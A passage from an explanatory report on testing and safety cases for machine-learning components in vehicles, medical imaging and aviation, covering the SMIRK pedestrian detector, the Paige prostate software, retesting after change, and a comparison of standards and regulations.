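| Sequences of five images with two or more misses, within 80 m | At most 1% | 0.13% | 2.3% |

The network alone failed the third requirement. The anomaly detector fixed that, but it also rejected real pedestrians, so the number missed within 50 metres rose from 165 to 2,927.

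Borg and colleagues conclude that SMIRK met every requirement, but their figures show that it failed the one in the last row. The written requirement allows at most 1% of sequences to have more than one miss. In the results section, they apply a 3% limit without explaining the change, and the 2.3% result passes only under that limit.

They also reported results for nine slices of the data: all images, near and far pedestrians, running and walking ones, partly hidden ones, men, women and children. They paid most attention to the children, whom the network often missed beyond 80 metres, outside the range of the requirements. The slice for men reveals a more serious problem, because the only man in the verification data is the construction worker:

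| Pedestrian | Images missed by the network alone | Images missed with anomaly detector |
|---|---|---|
| Woman in business clothes | 74 | 87 |
| Child | 4,126 | 4,329 |
| Construction worker | 54 | 2,600 |

The anomaly detector added 2,762 misses, all within 50 metres, and 2,546 of them were images of the worker. He appears in about a third of the images, so SMIRK missed him in roughly 8% to 9% of those taken within 50 metres. This is above the 7% limit, though the average of 3.2% is well below it. The anomaly detector had probably learned to treat his work clothes as abnormal, since nobody in the development data wore anything similar. A road worker is one of the people a car is most likely to meet on a country road. Borg and colleagues do not mention this problem, but readers can find it from the published results for each slice.

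They do acknowledge other weaknesses. SMIRK missed 22% of partly hidden pedestrians, meaning those at the edge of the image. The anomaly detector was so unreliable at close range that they switched it off for objects within 10 metres. The data contained almost nothing that SMIRK could mistake for a person except simple shapes such as cubes and cones, and every simulated pedestrian had the same radar signature. They have not analysed how the argument would apply to a real vehicle.

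For the whole-system tests, SMIRK's developers reduced 2,430 combinations of conditions to 25 scenarios with pedestrians, which they say cover every pair of conditions. But 25 scenarios cannot cover every pair, because six kinds of pedestrian and five walking directions already make 30. SMIRK started braking at once in all 25 scenarios but still hit the pedestrian in two. In one of these, the pedestrian started 20 metres away and ran towards the car, which was travelling at 16 m/s and had slowed only to 15.99 m/s when it hit. Emergency braking should have reduced the speed much more in the second or so before the collision, so the braking itself needs investigation. Both collisions counted as passes because the test required SMIRK only to start braking.

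The worker appeared in four of the scenarios, and the car avoided him each time. This is somewhat reassuring, but a system that failed in one in ten encounters would still pass four such tests about two-thirds of the time.

### Hazards that appear in use

Deployment can also reveal dangers that the original argument left out. *A deployment safety case for AI-assisted prostate cancer diagnosis* (Jia, Verrill and colleagues, 2025) examines the Paige Prostate Suite, which analyses images of prostate tissue for pathologists in English hospitals. The software reports whether a slide looks cancerous, highlights suspicious tissue and suggests a grade for the cancer. The pathologist makes the final diagnosis.

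Jia and colleagues mapped each step of the hospital's work and asked what would happen if the software's output was missing, unwanted, early, late or incorrect. They identified eight hazards. In one, the software correctly reports cancer but highlights too little of it. Paterson and colleagues say this hazard was discovered after deployment. Jia and colleagues call it a "more refined" definition in their table, so the developers had probably considered wrong highlighting in general but not this form of it.

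Either way, it requires a different test, because one that checks only whether the software reports cancer would count such a slide as a success. To find the problem, pathologists have to outline the cancer on each slide and compare the outline with the highlighted area. The developers trained the cancer detector using only the diagnosis for each slide, so testers might have to create the outlines. Jia and colleagues rate the hazard as unlikely and its consequences as minor, partly because a pathologist checks the slide and a patient usually has several samples.

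The way the hospital connected the software created another danger. To avoid sharing patients' identities, the hospital's system removed them before sending the images and matched the results to patients afterwards. A mistake in the matching could give one patient another's result, even if the software had analysed both correctly. To prevent this, the hospital's system creates a unique link to each patient's results. No set of test images would have exposed this problem, because it arises outside the network.

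### What to retest after a change

A safety case applies to one version of the system in one environment. Paterson and colleagues have the team log the safety case's assumptions about the hardware, sensors, software libraries and expected inputs. When something changes, the team can find which claims relied on the old assumption and repeat the tests that supported those claims.

| Change | What may no longer hold | What to retest |
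|---|---|---|
| Retrained network | All the test results | All requirements, on verification data that developers have not used, plus old failures |
| Compressed network or new computer | The results and the platform claim | All requirements on the new hardware, including speed |
| New camera or mounting position | The data and platform claims | New recordings from that camera |
| New city or season | The data claim and the overall failure rate | New combinations of conditions and local lookalikes |
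| New braking software | The requirement itself | The calculation behind the requirement, then whole-vehicle tests |

The last row is easy to overlook because the detector stays the same. If the old braking software acted after two detections and the new version waits for four, the detector may have to find signs earlier or more reliably. Waymo's cars began passing school buses after a change to the prediction software rather than to the part that recognised buses.

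To check whether compression has made the detector worse, the team should run both versions on the same images. Suppose each misses about 5% of 5,000 signs. The original finds 30 signs that the compressed version misses, and the compressed version finds 12 that the original misses, so the miss rate has risen by 18 / 5,000, or 0.36 percentage points. If each version had been tested on a separate set of 5,000 signs, the standard error of the difference would be about 0.44 points, and this rise could easily be chance. Using the same images reduces the standard error to √42 / 5,000, or 0.13 points, so the rise is unlikely to be chance. The team still has to check whether the compressed version meets the requirement, since a small but real loss may be acceptable.

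Retraining calls for more caution, because it can make the network fail on inputs it previously got right. The team can use old verification images to look for these new errors, but it needs new images to support the claim.

### Feeding failures back into the tests

Monitoring can show that a claim in the safety case is false. Suppose the team claims that the vehicles miss no more than one stop sign in 10,000, and the fleet passes 20,000 signs a week. If the claim is true, the vehicles will miss at most two signs a week on average. In one week the team finds seven misses. With an average of two, the chance of seven or more is about 0.5%, so the claim is probably false. The team should restrict the vehicles at once, for example by keeping them out of the conditions where the misses occurred, even if it doesn't yet know the cause.

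The vehicle itself can react faster than that. Paterson and colleagues recommend that if monitoring during operation shows the component is not meeting its requirements, the system should switch to another component or a safer way of operating. A vehicle whose camera and map disagree about a stop sign could slow down as if the sign were there.

After each confirmed failure, the team should add the recording to the regression tests and collect similar scenes from other locations, keeping some of them from the developers. If no entry in the list of conditions or hazards describes the failure, the team should add one. It should also mark the claim in the safety case that the failure contradicts. If leaves hid the sign, the failure contradicts the claim that the test data are sufficient. The team has to repair that claim even if retraining solves the problem with leaves, because the data may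 be missing other conditions too.

Monitoring needs correct answers that do not depend on the network. In *An evaluation of artificial intelligence assisted prostate biopsy reporting*, Browning, Colling and colleagues (2026) followed the use of the Paige software at three English hospital centres. In one phase, pathologists recorded their own diagnosis before seeing the software's output. Seeing it led them to make changes in 21 of 386 cases, five of which might have affected treatment. In a later phase, pathologists could look at the output from the start.

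When the software found nothing suspicious, the final diagnosis agreed with it in 77% to 83% of cases in the earlier phase and 87% to 100% in the later one. Nearly all the disagreements concerned a borderline finding, not definite cancer. The agreement rate may have changed because the two phases involved different patients. But pathologists who know that the software found nothing may also look less carefully, and any software errors they miss as a result are counted as agreement. This is another reason for the stop-sign team's labellers to draw their boxes without seeing the detector's.

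### Criticisms of safety cases

Critics argue that safety cases encourage confirmation bias, because the people who write them set out to show that a system is safe. In 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave's official 2009 review found that the people preparing the aircraft's safety case had missed the danger that the case should have revealed. They had widely assumed that the aircraft was already safe because it had flown for 30 years.

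SMIRK shows how this can happen without bad intentions. Engineers who had not developed the network led its verification, but the final report accepted a looser limit than the written requirement and overlooked the construction worker. Independence helps less if everyone is trying to complete the same argument. Somebody also needs the job of proving it wrong, with enough time and access to the results for each slice.

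Assurance 2.0, a method Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby proposed in 2020, makes this search part of writing the case. Developers look for defeaters and record what they did about each one. They may show that the defeater is false, change the system or the argument, or accept the defeater as a remaining doubt and explain why the risk is small. This is better than just asking reviewers to be critical, because later readers can see which objections the team considered, although the method cannot reveal a defeater that nobody thinks of.

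Another criticism is that the evidence is often too weak to support the claim. The AMLAS patterns repeatedly use the word "sufficient" without specifying how much is sufficient. Paterson and colleagues acknowledge that defining precise measures for safety requirements and justifying the requirements on data are still open problems. No general method could set the numbers, because a missed stop sign and a missed tumour cause different harm. The decision is therefore left to the team, which can lower the standard after seeing the results. To prevent this, the team should write down the limit, the number of tests and the conditions before verification begins, and have someone outside the project approve any later change.

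A safety argument can also make a narrower claim. If a network detects a long run of road signs without a miss, the result supports an upper limit on its miss rate under the tested conditions, but not a claim that the vehicle is safe.

Finally, a diagram of claims does not show how confident anyone should be in the conclusion. Suppose an assessor is 95% sure of each of the four claims in the verification argument. The chance that at least one is false could be as high as 4 × 5% = 20%, so confidence that all four are true could be as low as 80%. To guarantee 95% confidence in all four together, the assessor would need 98.75% confidence in each. A safety case with hundreds of claims would need much higher confidence in each.

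According to Paterson and colleagues, Burton and Herd (2023) developed an argument structure for machine learning that addresses how uncertainty affects confidence in the conclusion. But attaching a number to every claim can give a false impression of precision. The team can calculate confidence in its test results, but a figure such as "95% sure that the list of conditions is complete" is mostly a judgement. It is more useful to report the calculated figure and describe the remaining doubts separately, with the possible harm from each and the name of the person who accepted it.

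## What standards and regulators ask for

A carmaker that buys the stop-sign detector, an approval authority, and perhaps a court after a crash will judge the team's safety case against published standards and laws. As of December 2026, most of the documents that deal with neural networks are voluntary, and several are still drafts. Almost all of them describe what the tests must achieve and leave the team to choose the tests.

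### Guidance for any industry

SCSC published *Safety Assurance Objectives for Autonomous Systems* (SCSC-153B) in January 2022. No law requires anyone to follow it. It lists objectives, each with a short discussion and examples of how to meet it. Objective COM2-5 deals with test selection and reads, "The algorithm is verified with an appropriate level of coverage."

SCSC expects coverage measures for both the inputs and the inside of the model. For the inputs, it suggests sorting scenarios by weather, road type and traffic and covering the combinations, as the stop-sign team did with its 183 pairs. The measures for the inside depend on the type of model. In a random forest, which combines the answers of many decision trees, testers can count how many branches of each tree the verification data reach and focus on the tree with the lowest count. For neural networks, SCSC points to measures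 based on neurons, with the reservations described earlier. It gives no target percentage for input or internal coverage.

Objective COM2-4 covers boundaries. SCSC's example is a model that identifies species of iris from the size of their petals. A very wide, very short petal is within the range for each measurement, but no such flower exists, so nobody should expect a sensible answer. The stop-sign detector's team therefore has to establish which combinations of conditions its results apply to, as well as the limits of each condition. Under COM2-7, developers may need a small set of regression tests to rerun on every variant of the model.

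Several projects have used the SCSC objectives, but the working group does not yet consider them "proven through use" and says that their theoretical basis is much stronger than their practical one.

The international standards bodies ISO and IEC have published more general documents. ISO/IEC TR 5469 (2024) sorts AI components into three classes by whether existing functional safety standards can deal with them. Those standards are enough for the easiest class. They are not enough for the middle class, but developers can name the properties they need and find extra methods to achieve them. No known methods are enough for the hardest class. A stop-sign detector would probably belong in the middle class, so its team would have to explain which extra methods it used and why. TR 5469 is a technical report, so it can contain information but not requirements. Its successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, which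 was still in preparation in 2025, adds requirements as well as guidance and examples.

ISO/IEC TS 42119-2 (2025) applies an existing family of software-testing standards, ISO/IEC/IEEE 29119, to AI systems. That family includes boundary value analysis, pairwise testing and metamorphic testing, and it bases the choice of tests on risk. This is useful for a team whose testers come from ordinary software, but it doesn't specify how many test images they need for a condition such as fog.

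The EU AI Act is the only law that covers all these industries. For systems it classes as high-risk, Article 10 requires test data to be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. The data must also suit the place and setting in which the system will be used. Article 9 requires developers to test against measures and probability thresholds set beforehand, but lets them choose the threshold values.

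An amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for the uses the Act lists, such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. "EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force" (National Law Review, July 2026) gives both dates. Even then, the duties will affect cars and aircraft only indirectly. The Act leaves both to the EU's vehicle and aviation rules, and lawmakers must take the high-risk requirements into account when they write new ones.

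### Road vehicles

Most carmakers start with ISO 21448, which covers dangerous behaviour in vehicles with no broken parts. Its methods for deriving tests include boundary values, equivalence classes, field experience and the analysis of triggering conditions. Carmakers need evidence that the known hazardous scenarios are under control, and separate evidence that the remaining risk from unknown ones is low enough, but the standard does not set the acceptable level of risk.

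ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, extends this approach to AI components. Under it, engineers specify, check and maintain a data set much as they would a physical part. They check properties such as completeness, representativeness and independence from the other data sets. A PAS, or publicly available specification, is quicker to produce and more provisional than a full standard, and ISO has to convert it into another type of document or withdraw it within six years. Both ISO documents are voluntary.

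UL 4600, a voluntary American standard first published in 2020, requires a safety case for the whole autonomous product. It contains long lists of hazards, past mistakes and weak arguments that the case has to address. If an entry doesn't apply, the team can usually say so and explain why. For example, a shuttle operator could rule out motorway exits in one sentence, but would have to think before ruling out a sign turned the wrong way. The standard also calls for an assessor independent of the developers. It sets no minimum score for driving.

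Binding rules are coming. On 24 June 2026 the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, a United Nations body, adopted the first global rules for fully automated driving. They do not cover driver assistance, such as a stop-sign detector that only warns a human driver. According to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026), an automated system must drive at least as well as a competent human, and the manufacturer must support this with simulation, track tests and trials on real roads. Manufacturers also need credible test tools, an audited safety management system, and continuous monitoring of vehicles in use.

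These rules do not say how many tests a stop-sign team must run. GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), from a service that tracks vehicle regulations, includes the report of a March session at which Japan's representative explained that the drafts rely more on the safety management system, the safety case and monitoring than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria. The law firm Sidley likewise writes in *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) that the draft has no single performance measure that every vehicle must reach.

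The forum adopted the same rules in two votes because its members belong to two different treaties. CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* explains that under the 1958 agreement, manufacturers can sell a vehicle from one member country in the others without further checks. The secretary of the responsible working party told reporters he expected the rules to take effect in January 2027. UN News gave a much earlier date, about a month after the vote, but the secretary's date is safer to plan for.

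The United States, Canada and China are not in the 1958 agreement and voted under a 1998 agreement, which has no mutual recognition. According to NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026), each of these governments then starts its own process for adopting some or all of the rules, and a government that cannot adopt them explains why in writing. The Geneva vote therefore did not change American law by itself.

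A separate guidance document will explain how authorities should interpret the rules, and its drafts cover scenarios in more detail. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) summarises two proposals from April. Under the first, from the engineering association SAE International, an authority could point out situations missing from the manufacturer's tests and request evidence about them. It could also ask for variations within the ODD, at its boundaries, on leaving it or outside it. The second, from the European Commission, concerned the tests that the assessor uses to confirm the manufacturer's claims. These too could lie inside, at the edge of or outside the ODD, and the assessor could run them in simulation.

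For the stop-sign team, such a request might be for a test in fog slightly thicker than the ODD allows. The vehicle would have to recognise that it had left its permitted conditions, but the detector would not have to find the sign. These texts are proposals, and their wording may change. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the working party returned to the guidance in September 2026, the forum was due to discuss it in November, and the vote should follow in March.

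China has its own mandatory standard, which its industry ministry released in August 2026. It takes effect on 1 July 2027, according to China Daily's *Safety standard unveiled for autonomous driving systems* (2026). The standard covers cars, buses and lorries that drive themselves under limited conditions, with a driver on call (Level 3) or without one (Level 4), but not automated parking. Manufacturers must run simulation, field and road tests.

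The Chinese standard seems to specify more of the tests than the UN rules do. A German-language report from June, *Erste globale Automatisierte-Fahrregelung verabschiedet* (2026), describes standardised test scenarios in the version of the Chinese standard then awaiting approval. China's representative had told the UN working party that the national rule builds on the UN draft and adds more detailed provisions. Standard scenarios make it easier to compare vehicles, but developers can tune a vehicle to pass scenarios they know in advance.

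### Aviation

Aviation has the most detailed plans for neural networks but no finished rules yet. EASA presents Issue 02 of its concept paper as a first set of usable objectives, not as definitive guidance. However, EASA may refer to it in a certification review item, a document in which the agency sets out how it will treat a point in a certification project that existing rules do not settle. An applicant would find it hard to ignore an objective that appears there.

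EASA has since begun to turn this material into regulation. Its Notice of Proposed Amendment 2025-07 proposes detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in response to the AI Act's high-risk requirements. Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* says the proposal covers supervised and unsupervised learning, in systems that assist people or work in a team with them. EASA plans to add reinforcement learning and generative AI later. The public had three months to comment.

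Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* reports EASA as saying that the proposal is generic and that a second one has to connect it to the rules for areas such as aircraft and air traffic control. EASA had planned the second proposal for 2026. It had not appeared by late May, when the newest entry in EASA's *Notices of Proposed Amendment (NPAs)* was an update of the aerodrome rules from 28 April.

EASA commissioned a two-year research project on how a team can show that its data are complete. The final summary, *MLEAP* (Galibert, Belkacem and colleagues, May 2024), does not bind the agency. The project examined three uses: transcribing air traffic controllers' instructions, finding damage in pictures of aircraft, and the collision-avoidance system whose ODD appeared earlier.

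The project identified more than 15 factors that affect whether data are complete and representative. It then tested academic methods and commercial tools for measuring these properties. None could isolate even a subset of the factors, and all needed careful interpretation by experts. Some gave useful results for tables and images, but the attempts on speech were not helpful. Galibert and colleagues conclude that no single method or tool is enough. They recommend using the ODD to specify the data beforehand, then using the trained model's errors to find what is missing.

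A well-funded consortium with access to Airbus projects could not find a measure that shows whether data are complete. An assessor should therefore be suspicious if a supplier's safety case claims complete data on the basis of a single completeness score.

On corner cases, Galibert and colleagues distinguish changes at different levels of an image. The levels make a handy checklist for the stop-sign team:

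| Level | Possible stop-sign test |
|---|---|
| Pixel | Sensor noise in the dark |
| Domain | A foggy version of a clear scene |
| Object | A bent or faded sign |
| Scene | A stop sign next to a red advertising board |
| Scenario | A bus that pulls away and reveals the sign late |

One assessment rates statistical testing as suitable for exploring corner cases, and formal proof as useful when combined with statistical testing. It rates field trials and expert judgement as suitable only for very specific catastrophic scenarios. These ratings are judgements made in advance, not measured results.

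They also ask what a score of 95% means if nobody knows how the errors are distributed. The errors might all occur at one junction, as in the evening-sun example.

The aviation industry is writing its own standard, numbered ED-324 by the European organisation EUROCAE and ARP6983 by SAE International. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a committee presentation from August 2025, reports about 1,800 comments from the first ballot and gives June 2026 as the target for publication. EUROCAE's *WG-114*, the working group's page, now lists the standard as a draft due on 31 December 2026. The accompanying material on use cases is due in June 2027, so the first applicants may have to work without it.

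The standard's first issue will cover only supervised learning that ends before deployment, and only components that the safety analysis places at assurance levels C to E. Aviation grades software from A, where a failure could be catastrophic, to E, where it has no effect on safety. A network that guides an aircraft to the runway would therefore qualify only if other parts of the aircraft could catch its errors.

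Within that scope, the committee largely treats safety as meeting performance thresholds, which engineers derive from the needs of the whole system. The objectives are stricter when a failure could do more harm.

### Medicine and nuclear power

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) issued draft guidance on AI in medical devices in January 2025. It recommends that test data be independent of the development data and come from patients and clinics like those the device is intended for. It also recommends that manufacturers report results for relevant groups of patients, with confidence intervals. Even final FDA guidance is not binding, but manufacturers need the agency's permission to sell most of these devices, and a reviewer can ask why a manufacturer did not follow the recommendations.

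The FDA also lets manufacturers seek approval for some changes in advance. In a predetermined change control plan, the manufacturer describes how it may later modify the AI, how it will test each modification, and what result counts as a pass. If the FDA accepts the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without applying again. This is a good model for retraining because the manufacturer has to choose its tests and pass criteria before it knows how the new network performs.

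In Britain, NHS Digital's *Healthcare supplementary guidance for Assurance of Machine Learning* (February 2023) adapts AMLAS, the safety-case method from York, to health care and is advice to manufacturers. Its main warning about test data is that when the data include few cases of a rare disease variant, a high overall score is little evidence that the model can recognise that variant. NHS Digital therefore recommends including edge cases and using several performance measures.

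It also calls for doctors and other health professionals to judge whether the data are relevant, complete, accurate and balanced. They may notice problems that engineers miss. For instance, NHS Digital warns against assuming that a hospital's own records are unbiased, even when testing a system for that hospital. Equipment, procedures and patients change over the years, and these changes affect the data.

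Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation is at an earlier stage. It commissioned Adelard's *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), a consultants' report that it can use to develop its approach but that imposes no duties on anyone. Adelard considers testing limited because developers rarely specify the expected behaviour fully and cannot easily inspect how the model decides. It recommends analysing the whole system, including its operators, before the AI component. Teams can then look for ways for the system to tolerate the component's failures instead of relying on tests to rule them out.

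Adelard describes test data as typically completely independent of the training data. It should represent "the items of concern" but may contain them in different proportions from the training data, which would allow a test set with extra foggy images. Adelard also considers it infeasible in most cases to assure a system that keeps learning in operation, because every possible change in its behaviour would have to be safe.

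### The documents side by side

The table leaves out TR 5469 and MLEAP because they provide information but don't set requirements. A dash means that a document's public summaries give no specific requirement.

| Document | Binding? | Boundary cases | Known problems | Coverage | Independence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCSC-153B (SCSC) | No | Find where measured performance stops applying | Protect against typical errors | Inputs and model internals | Separate verification data, but overlap possible |
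| TS 42119-2 (ISO and IEC) | No | Boundary value analysis | Risk guides the choice of tests | Combinations of inputs | – |
| AI Act, high-risk duties (EU) | From December 2027 or August 2028 | Resilience to errors and inconsistencies | Known and foreseeable risks | Data that represent the setting of use | Independent test data |
| ISO 21448 and PAS 8800 (ISO) | No | Boundary values | Triggering conditions and field experience | Known scenarios, complete and representative data | Between data sets |
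| UL 4600 (UL) | No | Entering and leaving the ODD | Lists of hazards and past mistakes | An argument that the evidence covers the ODD | Independent assessor |
| Automated driving rules (UN) | From January 2027 under the 1958 agreement | Proposed guidance: tests at and beyond ODD limits | Monitoring and reporting in use | Manufacturer justifies its scenarios | Audit and confirmatory tests |
| Automated driving standard (China) | From July 2027 | – | – | Standardised scenarios; simulation, field and road tests | – |
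| Concept paper and NPA 2025-07 (EASA) | Not yet, except through individual projects | Edge and corner cases | Outliers and adversarial inputs | Complete and representative data | Between people and between data sets |
| ED-324 / ARP6983 (SAE International and EUROCAE) | Draft of a voluntary standard | – | Reports of open problems | Data quality requirements | – |
| AI device guidance (FDA) | No | Results for groups of patients | Limitations disclosed to users | Patients and clinics like those in use | Separate test data |
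| AMLAS supplement (NHS Digital) | No | Edge cases in the data | Rare variants of disease | Several measures, varied patients | As in AMLAS |
| Report for the nuclear regulator (Adelard) | No | Warning that tests can miss edge cases | "Items of concern" | Data that represent those items | Completely independent test data |

The documents are most consistent on independence, and all those that mention test data call for some separation from development. They differ most on "coverage", which can mean combinations of weather conditions, branches in a decision tree, groups of patients or a list of driving scenarios. A supplier that claims "full coverage" under one document may have done very little of what another requires.

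### Who decides what is sufficient

These documents rely heavily on words such as "sufficient", "appropriate" and "representative", which arguably let developers decide for themselves what testing is enough. For example, two manufacturers could both state in their safety cases that they had tested their stop-sign detectors sufficiently in fog, even if one had driven past 60 different signs and the other past 3,000, both without a miss. With 95% confidence, those results support a miss rate below about 5% for the first detector and 0.1% for the second.

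Some of these documents acknowledge the problem. SCSC says it uses words like "appropriate" so that its guidance fits many industries, and it expects users to describe and justify how they interpret them. The justification helps only if someone competent reads it and can reject it. SMIRK's developers published their whole safety case, but in it they still accepted a looser limit than the written requirement.

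The drafting of the UN guidance shows how hard it is to agree on anything more exact. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026) summarises an April proposal from the European Commission on what "sufficient" means in a paragraph about testing the fall-back response, which is how the vehicle reacts when automated driving can't continue. Under the proposal, manufacturers would explain why they chose their scenarios and justify the total number. The revised proposal dropped references to statistical methods for deciding the sample size. That seems a mistake, because a manufacturer can write a justification for 60 tests without any calculation, and the authority then has no common way to tell whether 60 are enough.

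Vague wording also matters more when countries recognise each other's approvals. A manufacturer could apply to the authority that interprets "sufficient" most loosely, then sell the vehicle in every country that applies the rules under the 1958 agreement. Shared guidance is meant to prevent this, but it works only if it is specific.

Defenders of open wording make a good case that no fixed threshold would suit every environment. A rule might require 3,000 foggy approaches to different stop signs without a miss. A shuttle bus that passes the same six signs all year could never meet it. The rule would be too weak for a large fleet that passes 100,000 signs on a foggy day, because a system with a 0.1% miss rate could pass the test and still miss 100 signs that day.

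Fixed limits can work for a narrow task. UN Regulation No. 157, an older rule for automated lane keeping on motorways, sets out when a vehicle must avoid hitting a slower car that cuts in. If the other car's sideways movement has been visible for long enough, the vehicle has to avoid a collision whenever

time to collision > v / (2 × 6 m/s²) + 0.35 s

where *v* is the difference in speed. At a difference of 10 metres per second, the limit is 10 / 12 + 0.35 = 1.18 seconds. Any test engineer can check this, and no manufacturer can reinterpret it. But the formula assumes braking at 6 m/s², which few cars can manage on snow, so even this simple threshold belongs to a particular environment. The EU's rules for approving fully automated vehicles, on EUR-Lex, take a similar approach and set parameters for the traffic scenarios that manufacturers and authorities use.

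No comparable formula exists for recognising a dirty sign behind a branch. If a regulator published a fixed set of such images instead, developers would soon fit their networks to it. A secret set that changes every year would stay useful for longer, but somebody would have to collect and label it for each country and type of camera.

The defenders are therefore right about fixed numbers of tests and fixed scores, but this does not justify leaving everything open, because a regulator could fix the calculation. For example, it could require every manufacturer to state the failure rate that its tests support in each important condition, at 95% confidence, counting only independent tests. The manufacturer with 60 foggy approaches would have to write "below 5%" in its application, and the authority could compare that with the number of signs the vehicles will pass in fog. The same rule would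 apply to the shuttle and the large fleet. The shuttle's operator could still argue that it had tested all six signs in every condition on the route, and the authority would see at once that this was a different kind of argument.

Choosing the limits before testing would also help. The AI Act will require this, and the FDA's change plans already do. SAE International's proposal to let authorities request missing scenarios would help too, because a manufacturer could not then prepare only for its own tests. But this power is of little use to an authority without engineers who can read a coverage table. Under the proposal, the extra tests should also be reasonable and suit the existing test tools, so a manufacturer whose simulator cannot render wet leaves might argue that authorities cannot request scenarios that include them.
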